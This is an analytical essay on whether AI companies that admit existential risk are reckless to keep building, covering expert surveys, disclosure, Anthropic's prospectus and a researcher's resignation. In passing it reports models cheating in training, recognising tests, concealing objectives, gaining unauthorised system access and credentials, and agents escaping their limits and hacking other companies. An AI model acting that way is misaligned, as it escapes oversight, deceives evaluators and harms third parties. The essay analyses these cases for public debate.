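These are the median answers from a single panel in May and June 2026. A journalist who left out the condition and deadline could accurately report that experts put the risk at 0.08% or at 10%.

### What AI researchers think

The standard survey of researchers is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, from October 2023, in which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. The survey is old for the field, but *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which put its question to 241 AI models, still used it as the human benchmark in November 2026. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping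 frontier development. However, people can support that policy while giving very different probabilities of catastrophe.

In the 2023 survey, nearly everyone answered a question about the long-run effects of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, assuming such machines will one day exist. Participants also received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. The main one was how likely advances in AI were to wipe out humanity or disempower it in a "similarly permanent and severe" way.

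| Question | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run effect is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming such machines exist | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The third row should not be higher than the second, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but naming a particular route to disaster seems to have made it feel more likely. If wording alone can move the median from 5% to 10%, a difference of a few points between two executives' estimates means very little.

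Amodei's and Hubinger's estimates are higher than the typical researcher's, but not far from those of others in the field, since about half of the researchers asked directly about extinction gave at least 10%. The mean answer to the main question was 16.2%, well above the median because a minority gave very high figures. Most participants (68%) thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes.

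Hubinger's figure is close to the 10% that the typical researcher gave to the loss-of-control question in a 2022 survey, as Fortune (2026) pointed out, but his claim is far stronger. He was talking about everyone dying within ten years, whereas the survey question set no deadline and also covered futures in which people survive but lose power.

Only about 15% of the researchers invited in 2023 took part in Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024). A commenter objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have bothered to open the survey. Grace and colleagues checked for this kind of bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates. This is somewhat reassuring, but it cannot fully establish what the people who didn't respond believe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an extreme case of self-selection. Before a Harvard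 event on the subject began, the audience gave a mean of 50.5% on a slightly altered version of the main question.

### Whether the numbers mean anything

Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain can check how often it rained on hundreds of such days. Nobody can do this for human extinction, because it has never happened and no one would be left to check the forecast. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, adds that the public takes "10%" from the head of a safety team as an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such events. Grace and colleagues similarly concede that their own participants are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

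The critics are right that no one can show 10% is a better estimate than 3%, and asking more people doesn't help much if they are all guessing. In a 2022 forecasting tournament that Grace and colleagues cite, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record on other questions) gave 0.38%. There is no past data to settle this roughly eightfold disagreement.

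But the same objection applies to low estimates. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, at below 0.01%, and no frequency data supports that figure either. Evidence too weak to support an estimate of 10% is also too weak to support one of 0.01%, and such uncertainty is not normally a reason to worry less about a technology that might kill everyone.

For a charge of recklessness, whether the true chance of catastrophe is 5% or 25% matters less than whether the speaker believes the estimate. Suppose an engineer thinks a new kind of bridge has a one in ten chance of collapsing and opens it to traffic anyway. The lack of data on such bridges would be a poor defence, because the engineer still believed the danger was serious. A sincere p(doom) is evidence of the same kind of belief, however a court would treat it.

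However, a stated chance of catastrophe is evidence only of the belief stated. Amodei's 25% does not show that he thinks there is a one in four chance of extinction, and Hubinger's 10% is his own estimate, not Anthropic's. Refusing to give a number does not show a lack of concern either. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know his probability of literal extinction, but in the same post he called the current pace "frankly terrifying". Critics who count only percentages will be hardest on the people who were most specific, which will encourage everyone else to be vague.

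These numbers also don't measure any one company's responsibility. Hubinger was estimating the chance that AI kills everyone, whoever builds it. If Anthropic closed, most of that risk might remain, or it might even rise if less careful companies took Anthropic's place. The engineer with the bridge has no such excuse, because nobody falls if that engineer doesn't build it. To argue from p(doom) that a company is reckless, a critic also needs an estimate of how much danger that company adds, and nobody in the table has given one.

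## The view that openness answers the charge of concealment

Unlike the cigarette makers, the AI companies announced this danger themselves, so a defender can fairly say that the general charge of concealment is false. But outsiders also need to know how particular models behave and what the companies do about it, and the companies have been less open about both.

### The case for the defence

Cigarette makers kept denying a danger that outside scientists had already demonstrated, whereas OpenAI announced in 2023 that its methods would not scale to superintelligence when no critic could have proved it. Nobody had built a system that the methods had failed to align. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that company leaders were saying the same things before they had AI companies, and often before they worked in the industry. Sam Altman, for example, warned about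 superhuman AI in 2015, ten months before he and others founded OpenAI.

The companies have also published unfavourable results about their own models. Anthropic reported that Claude cheated in training and recognised some of its tests, and OpenAI reported that its long-task model had failed in ways its evaluations missed. In October 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a US company must issue before selling shares to the public. In it, the company disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) describes one incident in which a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic added that it had found no evidence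 of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

Two senators have used the companies' own disclosures to build their cases. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders argues for a ban on superintelligence partly because "the very people building this technology admit" the danger. After the prospectus came out, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Dario Amodei that the risks in it "demand greater scrutiny" before they become entangled with the public markets.

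Anthropic warned investors that its own public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation" (quoted in Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*). A company that wanted to hide the danger would hardly have spent three years publishing statements that its opponents could use as evidence. Some critics reply that the warnings are advertising, but even if they are, accurate warnings don't conceal the danger.

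Nobody can plausibly accuse these companies of hiding the central problem, but their openness about it is only a partial defence. A regulator who reads "Our methods will fail for superintelligence" still doesn't know whether the model released last month is failing now, how often, or whether anyone inside the company objected to the release.

### What departing staff could not say

Employees are best placed to supply that kind of detail, but OpenAI made it expensive for them to do so. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise it and not to reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring without signing, said he had expected to give up equity worth about 85% of his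 family's net worth.

Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the provision and that it embarrassed him. Vox then published company documents, some signed by him, that gave OpenAI broad powers to take back vested equity. Within days, OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

These terms were in use when OpenAI published its superalignment announcement in July 2023. The company was saying publicly that its methods would fail for future systems, while its exit paperwork discouraged the people who knew its current practices from criticising them. This is the closest thing in the record to the tobacco companies' concealment, but it still falls some way short, because a ban on criticism doesn't prove that the silenced people had anything damning to say.

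On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two, including Neel Nanda, at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously. They argued that AI companies have a lot of private information about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, but only weak duties to share it with governments and none to share it with the public. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much, because they mostly protect people who report crimes, and many of the risks involved nothing illegal.

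The signatories asked companies for four commitments:

1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk.
2. To set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. To let staff discuss risks openly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against staff who go public with confidential information about risk after other routes have failed.

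The first request has made the most progress. Anthropic had also used some non-disparagement agreements, and in July 2024 its cofounder Sam McCandlish said that people who had signed them were free to say so, and that the company would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers part of the second request by requiring large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. It also protects employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or their managers, but only if their job is to deal with such risks. The fourth request was meant to protect employees who go to a newspaper, which the act does not do.

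Staff now talk more freely. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with him and kept his job, which would have been hard to imagine at OpenAI in early 2024. His case is weaker evidence about more junior staff, who may have more to lose than a well-known safety researcher.

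### Late and partial disclosure

The 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face tested how quickly a company reports bad news. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) gives a chronology. Agents began escaping their limits inside OpenAI in May and soon reached the internet. They were much more active online in June and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI gave a public account at the end of July. In August, an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, showed that the incident was much worse than the first announcements implied.

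Yudkowsky and So8res want the industry shut down, so they have no reason to judge it generously. Even so, a delay of about two months matters when the danger is a system already loose on the internet. Whether the delay amounts to concealment depends on what OpenAI's managers knew in June, and a chronology of the agents' behaviour can't establish that. The company might have been slow to tell people, or it might have been slow to find out, which would be alarming but would not be concealment.

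Anthropic's critics complain about disclosures that are easy to miss. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the accusation that Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy over time, for example by removing a commitment to plan for pauses, without openly acknowledging this to the public. Anthropic publishes each version, so a determined reader can compare them, but very few people will. A company can use this to change a promise without technically hiding the change.

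The draft prospectus that Reuters reviewed in September also did not disclose how much Anthropic spends on safety research, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). Earlier that month, the company had said that safety work took about 6% of its research computing power in one sample week in July. That is better than no figure, but a single week doesn't show whether the share is rising.

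### What Anthropic told investors

The prospectus is the longest risk statement any frontier developer has published. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 for SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mills puts the section at 69,800 words, more than four times the 15,600 in the equivalent part of Meta's filing. The prospectus's risk section would take nearly five hours to read at an ordinary speed.

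The best-known sentence in Anthropic's SEC filing contains several qualifications. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes it in full. The sentence begins "Concerns have been raised" and attributes the concerns to people "within our organization" as well as to researchers, regulators and others. They are concerned that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if companies build and run it without appropriate safeguards, particularly if someone misuses it or gives it a lot of autonomy. Anthropic does not say whether it shares this concern, and it gives no probability.

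Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result". The models also write a growing share of the company's code and do some of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to catch it. Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO statement*, cites a related admission that a flaw in one model could pass into later ones and compound in ways that are hard to detect, and quotes a warning that Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration in its own progress "until after it has occurred".

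Anthropic warned that an AI catastrophe could cause more damage than any single insurer could cover, and possibly more than the whole insurance industry.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews AI companies' documents, objects in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic's filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that the company treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering nuisance. He thinks Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible, and that it played down the danger "quite a lot".

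One way to check this is to set the prospectus beside what Anthropic and its staff had said elsewhere.

| Subject | In the prospectus | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | People inside and outside the company have raised concerns about it | Hubinger, September 2026: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" |
| Reliability of safety measures | Safeguards "are incomplete" and may fail | *Core Views*, 2023: "We do not know how to train systems to robustly behave well" |
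| Testing | The ability to measure alignment may decline | Amodei, January 2026: models' awareness of tests makes all testing before release much more uncertain |
| AI that improves AI | Progress could go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" | Amodei, September 2026: self-improvement could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results |

Mowshowitz is clearly right about extinction. The State of AI quotes Hubinger's remark and also reports him saying that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". An investor would probably have found that sentence more useful than "Concerns have been raised". Hubinger may not speak for the company, but he did write "we", while the company's lawyers evidently preferred a sentence that doesn't say who raised the concerns.

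His criticism is less convincing for the rest of the table. The warnings about testing and self-improvement are about as serious in the prospectus as in Amodei's essays, and the one about measurement is arguably more serious. In January, Amodei described a problem with current tests. By October, the company was telling investors that the problem might grow as its models improved, and anyone arguing that developers cannot verify alignment can now cite that securities filing.

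Anthropic did soften the presentation, though. On its website for investors, it displayed a passage about how AI could, "if managed well", speed up science and economic growth and bring cures for major diseases within reach. Readers had to go to the documents to learn about the models that conceal their objectives.

### Written for shareholders

Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, accepts that the prospectus is candid but complains that it counts only what AI could cost Anthropic's shareholders. It mentions harm to anyone else only insofar as that harm might become an expense for the company. For example, when Anthropic discusses progress outrunning its safeguards, the consequence it gives is that this could adversely affect its business.

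The warning about insurance shows how a disclosure written for investors can leave out what a risk means for the public. It warns shareholders that a catastrophe could leave Anthropic with an enormous uninsured bill. It follows that victims might never receive compensation, because neither Anthropic nor its insurers could pay, but the company has no reason to spell this out in a prospectus.

Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about harm to people who have no stake in the company. One part would set out who checks the AI's work, and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it. He notes that the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills. Delaware law already requires Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct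 affects, and it could expand that report.

He supports the proposal with a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with Oxfam. Some of his examples fit poorly. Anthropic was not responsible for a Dutch fraud algorithm that wrongly flagged people, or for the trauma of a Kenyan worker who labelled toxic text, so these can hardly be failures of disclosure on its part. But his main point doesn't depend on them. Securities law sets out what a company owes its investors, and nobody should expect the resulting document to serve as a warning to the world.

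### Telling people and asking them

Brian Mulberry, a market strategist quoted by Ortutay, praised the filing because it lets people understand the risks before deciding whether to take part. That is a good defence as far as investors are concerned. Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, more than three weeks after publishing the warnings, so anyone put off by the warnings could choose not to invest. Many people bought anyway. By 20 November, Anthropic and some existing shareholders had sold 1.127 billion shares, worth about $93.5 billion at the offer price. The stock closed its first day up 17%.

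None of this shows that informed people find the danger acceptable. If AI kills everyone, shareholders will be no worse off than anyone else, so the risk of extinction gives investors no financial reason to avoid the stock, even if they fully believe Hubinger's warning.

People who didn't invest face the same danger but had no comparable choice. As Direct Message News observes of the prospectus, "Nobody asked everyone else." A surgeon who explains the risks of an operation still needs the patient's consent, and the patient can refuse. No one can opt out of a loss of control over AI, and better disclosure can't give people that choice.

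One could reasonably object that this standard is too high. Governments don't ask each citizen before a nuclear power station opens or a new aircraft is approved. They decide on citizens' behalf, through regulators that can refuse. By that standard, what matters is whether some public body has agreed to the risk, or at least had a real chance to refuse it. When Amodei called for legislation in November 2026, he in effect acknowledged that the public did not yet have an adequate way to refuse.

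American polls from 2025 suggest what the public might say if asked, but they predate the summer's escapes and the many warnings that followed.

| Pollster | People surveyed | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | 5,023 | 50% were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use, and 10% more excited. 57% rated its risks to society as high, against 25% for its benefits. |
| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, spring 2025 | 3,128 | 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed. |
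| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 | 64% said nobody should build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever. 5% wanted it as fast as possible. |

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on AI, and a phrase like "proven safe" in a poll question can influence the answers. The Special Competitive Studies Project is less inclined to favor limits and worries about the United States falling behind China, so the similar result in its poll is more persuasive. The two polls make it hard to claim that the public has quietly agreed to the current pace.

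The polls measure unease about AI much better than they measure knowledge of what the companies have admitted. In the Pew survey, just under half of respondents said they had heard or read a lot about AI, but that covers everything from homework to job losses. Someone could have read a great deal without learning that the people who make the models don't know how to align much stronger ones.

The companies' warnings also reach some audiences better than others. Readers of Amodei's January essay learned that he thought humanity "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". Television viewers learned less when Anderson Cooper asked him in September whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Amodei changed the subject to whether Coxon had mainly been criticising Anthropic, which Coxon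 soon denied. So8res is Nate Soares, the president of MIRI and a severe critic of Anthropic. An awkward moment in an interview is not concealment, particularly since Amodei has published his own estimate of the risk of disaster. But most people will never read a long essay on his website, and they would want an answer to Cooper's question.

### Whether disclosure loosens restraint

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) that disclosure can make behaviour worse. In their experiment, 147 students played a game about jars of coins. Estimators saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned money for guessing its value accurately. Advisers could study the jar properly before suggesting a figure to an estimator.

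The researchers paid some advisers more when the estimator's guess was accurate and others more when it was high, which gave the second group a reason to exaggerate. Only some of the estimators paired with that second group learned about this conflict of interest.

| Average | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
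| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |

The conflict alone raised the advice by $3.68, and disclosing it raised the advice by another $4. Estimators who knew about the conflict trusted the advice less, guessing $6.02 below it on average, compared with $3.35 for those who didn't know. That extra $2.67 was less than the $4 increase in the advice, so their guesses still rose. They earned less than estimators who weren't told, while their advisers earned more.

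Cain and colleagues offered two explanations. Advisers may have exaggerated further because they expected estimators to mark their advice down. They may also have felt that disclosure gave them moral permission to exaggerate, because the estimators had been warned and the outcome was now their problem.

The first explanation doesn't apply well to AI companies. A developer has no reason to make its models more dangerous just because the public has started to discount its reassurances. The second might apply, since an executive who has warned the Senate, published bad test results and filled 93 pages with risks could then feel entitled to carry on. Whether anyone at these companies feels that way is unknown, and an experiment with students and small sums of money can't settle it. The companies also deal with the same regulators, customers and journalists year after year, which gives them reasons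 for restraint that an anonymous adviser lacks. Nobody can observe whether Anthropic would have behaved better or worse if it had kept quiet.

In one respect the problem is worse with AI than in the experiment, because the estimators could have ignored the advice altogether, whereas a bystander cannot opt out of AI.

*Nothing to Declare* (2014), a later paper by Sunita Sah and Loewenstein, found that disclosure improved advisers' behaviour when they could avoid a conflict of interest. Advisers who could choose whether to have a conflict were more likely to turn it down if they had to disclose it. AI executives usually say they have no such choice, because competitors would build the same systems without them. If they are right, the 2005 experiment is the closer match, and there is some reason to worry that confessing makes it easier to continue. If they are wrong and could have stopped, the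 2014 result suggests that having to admit the danger should have pushed them towards stopping, but three years of admissions have not had that effect.

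## The view that continuing after the admission is reckless, and the developers' reply

People who accuse the companies of recklessness mostly believe what the companies say about the danger. Their complaint is that the companies said it and then kept building. In ordinary moral terms (courts apply stricter tests), the accusation has four premises:

1. The developer believes there is a serious chance that its technology will cause a catastrophe.
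2. It admits that it has no method to prevent this.
3. By building the technology, it makes a catastrophe more likely.
4. Nothing that anyone gains from the building is enough to justify this.

If all four are true, the developer is reckless, however openly it described the danger. The companies' statements are strong evidence that they believe there is a danger and lack a method to prevent it, at least for superintelligence. Critics still have to show that a particular company adds to the danger without a good enough reason, and most of the disagreement is about those two points.

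### A resignation and a reply

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in the posts, which Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives* quotes. He thought many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

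Coxon called joining this race a "hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack", the chat program where staff discuss their work. He also said that trying to solve alignment at racing speed should require "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available". That standard puts the burden of proof on Anthropic, which would have to show good grounds for ruling out the alternatives, not just say that its plan might be the best one. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, has long argued similarly that developers should have to show a system is safe before releasing it, as the builders of a nuclear power station must.

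According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon's complaint was that the safety work is inadequate to the pressure the companies are under. He did not accuse Anthropic of faking that work. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. He had been there only four months and did not work on alignment, so he is not a strong witness to how the company treats safety from day to day, but his argument hardly depends on inside knowledge. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so it is hard to claim that he was trying to raise their value, although he still held equity in OpenAI.

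Former employees had issued similar warnings before, but this time a senior colleague who was staying agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of extinction at more than 10%. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he added, "I believe Anthropic is trying its best", but said that the company did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to".

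Samuel Marks, who leads another of Anthropic's oversight teams, added in a personal capacity that more senior employees were generally more worried. He said the companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He also said researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

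Two people responsible for this work at Anthropic had accepted both the danger and the lack of a solution. Hubinger's defence was about effort, which doesn't answer Coxon's charge that nobody should be running the race at all. People can try their best at something and still be reckless to do it. To answer the charge, Hubinger would need to add that people are safer with Anthropic in the race than out of it. He presumably believes this, since he still works there, but he didn't argue for it in his reply.

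Five days after the resignation, Dario Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) compared Coxon's thread with the essay Amodei had published the day before and found that the two men agreed about the danger but not about what to do. Coxon thought that preventing a global race might take "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", while Amodei wanted to slow down without halting.

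This exchange also answers Fortune's (2026) complaint that Coxon's post was another doomsday warning that left the public anxious and unsure what to do next. Coxon had mentioned a possible ban, and he thought incidents like the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American companies more achievable. He was vague about who would impose a ban and how anyone would enforce it abroad, but someone doesn't need a complete plan for the rest of the world to be right that a company should stop.

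The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport was more disturbed by the replies than by the resignation. He titled his response *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. "Threatened" is unfair to Hubinger, who was warning people, but Newport's anger is easy to understand, because in most industries a company would withdraw a product if its head of safety gave it a one in ten chance of killing everybody.

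### The harsher version, and the doubters

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go much further than Coxon. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that everyone will die if "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques". Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas project, quotes this central claim.

If the critics are right that a careful company's superintelligence would kill everyone as surely as a careless one's, most of the developers' reply fails. There would be no point in the careful company building it first, and no benefit could outweigh the risk, because nobody would be alive to enjoy it.

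But their case depends on near-certain failure, which most AI researchers don't expect. The median researcher in the large 2023 survey gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. Coxon's version is harder to dismiss because it doesn't require failure to be so likely. Even a 5% chance of killing everyone would be an extraordinary risk for a private company to take with other people's lives.

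Others doubt that the danger is so great. The security experts Hall interviewed for *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* argued that the incidents on record call for tighter oversight rather than panic. The Next Web notes that many serious researchers put the risk far below Hubinger's figure, some of them at effectively zero. If these doubters are right, the companies are much less dangerous than they think. They would still be open to the charge of recklessness, because it depends on what they believed when they went ahead.

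### Why the developers think they should continue

The developers' main reply is that the world would be in more danger without them. They offer four reasons.

**Others will build it anyway.** If a company closes, its rivals keep its customers and hire its researchers. Amodei wrote in September that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made much the same argument about the country as a whole: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him adding that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters".

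This is a strong argument against expecting one company to solve the problem by quitting, but a weaker one for joining the race or developing the technology at full speed. If the result is the same whoever builds the technology, then a company that stays out does no harm either, and its founders could have done other work. To justify taking part, a company has to improve the result, or at least produce benefits that nobody else would.

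Amodei also told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that the United States could stay ahead of China either by accelerating or by holding China back, and that the more it accelerated, "the less time you have to be careful". He favoured export controls on chips partly for this reason. So someone can accept everything he says about China without concluding that American companies should go as fast as they can.

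**Amodei argues that a careful company at the frontier makes its rivals more careful.** He calls this the "Race to the Top". A company that leads the field, he says, can publish safety methods for others to copy and attract the best staff with its responsible practices, which forces competitors to match it. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

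Some evidence beyond his own experience supports this. After Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable frameworks within about eight months. Governments were also pressing the companies for such policies at the time, so Anthropic doesn't deserve all the credit. A framework reduces the danger only if the company still follows it when doing so becomes expensive.

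Amodei concedes that Anthropic contributes to the speed that he now considers dangerous. The strategy works best for a company in the lead, but being ahead speeds up the whole field because rivals hurry to catch up. He still thinks Anthropic's record shows that the strategy has been right overall, and he says the company has several times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

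**Safety research needs frontier models.** Researchers can't study how a model deceives its supervisors if no model can deceive anyone. Amodei describes current models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. Nolan notes that Anthropic and OpenAI also hope stronger models will do much of the research needed to make later ones safe.

The argument that safety research needs stronger models was more persuasive when models were weak. In 2026 researchers have models that hack, cheat and recognise tests, and they are far from explaining all of this behaviour. That is a good reason to study these models, but not much of a reason to build stronger ones. Amodei partly agrees, since he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The need for research also justifies building a strong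 model more easily than selling it to millions of people, although Anthropic would answer that sales pay for the research.

**The world will need aligned AI to defend itself.** Amodei expects well-made AI to be among the best tools against AI that other people build carelessly or use maliciously. Computer security is the clearest case. Yudkowsky and colleagues recount that by March 2026 Anthropic had found that its Mythos model could hack at the level of a national intelligence service, and that in April it announced Project Glasswing to try to prevent the cybersecurity crisis such models would cause. If somebody was going to build such a model, it was better for defenders to have one early.

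The same episode can also be used to criticize Anthropic, which created the ability that it then had to defend people from. The bigger difficulty is that the defending AI has to be trustworthy. Today's models may be trustworthy enough, since they are mostly well-behaved and people can still check them to some extent. But if nobody knows how to align superintelligence, nobody can count on an aligned superintelligence to protect the world from a misaligned one.

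### The benefits of not waiting

Developers can also accept that they add some danger and argue that the benefits outweigh it. Amodei has personal reasons to feel strongly about the benefits. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years. If he is right, each year of delay would lead to many preventable deaths.

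A rough calculation shows the limits of this argument. About 60 million people die each year, a little under 1% of everyone alive. Suppose, very generously, that powerful AI would prevent all of those deaths as soon as it arrived. Counting only people alive now, a year's delay would still save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of extinction by one percentage point. Someone who thinks a year of extra research would lower that chance from 10% to 9% should therefore prefer to wait. The case for delay is stronger if AI would prevent fewer deaths, or if the lives of future generations count too.

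The benefits of AI are a good reason to want it eventually, but they justify developing it as fast as possible only for someone who thinks the risk is small or that a delay would barely reduce it. The developers who talk most about the danger have said that the risk is large and that a delay would reduce it substantially.

### What happens with and without the company

The reply that others would build anyway depends on comparing risks in different possible worlds. An example with invented percentages helps to keep these risks apart.

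Suppose a careful company is deciding whether to leave the AI race. If it leaves, its less careful rivals continue and the chance of catastrophe is 12%. If it stays, its safety work and its influence on those rivals lower the chance to 10%. The company would still be helping to build something with a one in ten chance of ending in disaster, but the charge of recklessness fails because staying reduces the danger.

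Now suppose that the company's arrival some years earlier had led investors to put more money into AI and rivals to release models sooner than they had planned. Without the company, the race would have been slower and the risk only 8%, so its decision to enter raised the risk by two percentage points.

| Situation | Chance of catastrophe (invented) | Difference from the current race |
|---|---|---|
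| The company takes part in the current race | 10% | None |
| It leaves now and its rivals carry on | 12% | 2 points higher |
| It never entered, and the race stayed slower | 8% | 2 points lower |
| All the leading companies slow down together | 3% | 7 points lower |

The 12% and the 8% can both be right, because quitting AI development is different from never having started. The people running Anthropic now may be right to stay even if the founders may have been wrong to start the company, just as somebody who carelessly starts a fire shouldn't walk away from it. Critics who argue that Anthropic accelerated AI from the beginning make a serious accusation about its past, but it doesn't follow that the company should close tomorrow.

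The last row matters most. The company saves two points by staying in the race, but a joint slowdown would save seven. Suppose it could give such a slowdown a 30% chance by leaving in protest, and no chance at all by staying. The risk if it left would be:

(70% × 12%) + (30% × 3%) = 8.4% + 0.9% = 9.3%

That is lower than 10%, so the company should leave, even though its departure would make the race more dangerous if the protest failed. But a company at the frontier may have more influence than one that has given up. If it stayed and used its position to give a slowdown a 20% chance, the risk would be:

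(80% × 10%) + (20% × 3%) = 8% + 0.6% = 8.6%

In this version the company should stay, but only because it is pushing for the slowdown. If it stayed and did nothing to bring one about, the risk would remain at 10%, and the fact that leaving would have made things worse would be a poor excuse.

Anthropic has taken some action towards a slowdown. In June 2026, for instance, Amodei announced a legislative proposal on testing frontier models and promised substantial financial backing for it. But testing models is not the same as slowing down, and he did not call for an industry-wide slowdown until September. By then, according to Nolan, more than 1,300 people at the leading AI companies had already signed a July letter asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development.

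### The missing comparison

To use this defence with real numbers, Anthropic would need estimates of the risk both with and without the company. Hubinger's 10% and Amodei's 25% are both estimates for a world that includes Anthropic, so neither shows whether the company has raised or lowered the risk.

Amodei does make the right comparison when he says that by operating responsibly, Anthropic could reduce the overall risk "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist". But he has more incentive than anyone else to believe this, and his statement doesn't include the size of the effect or how he weighed the company's influence on safety against its influence on speed.

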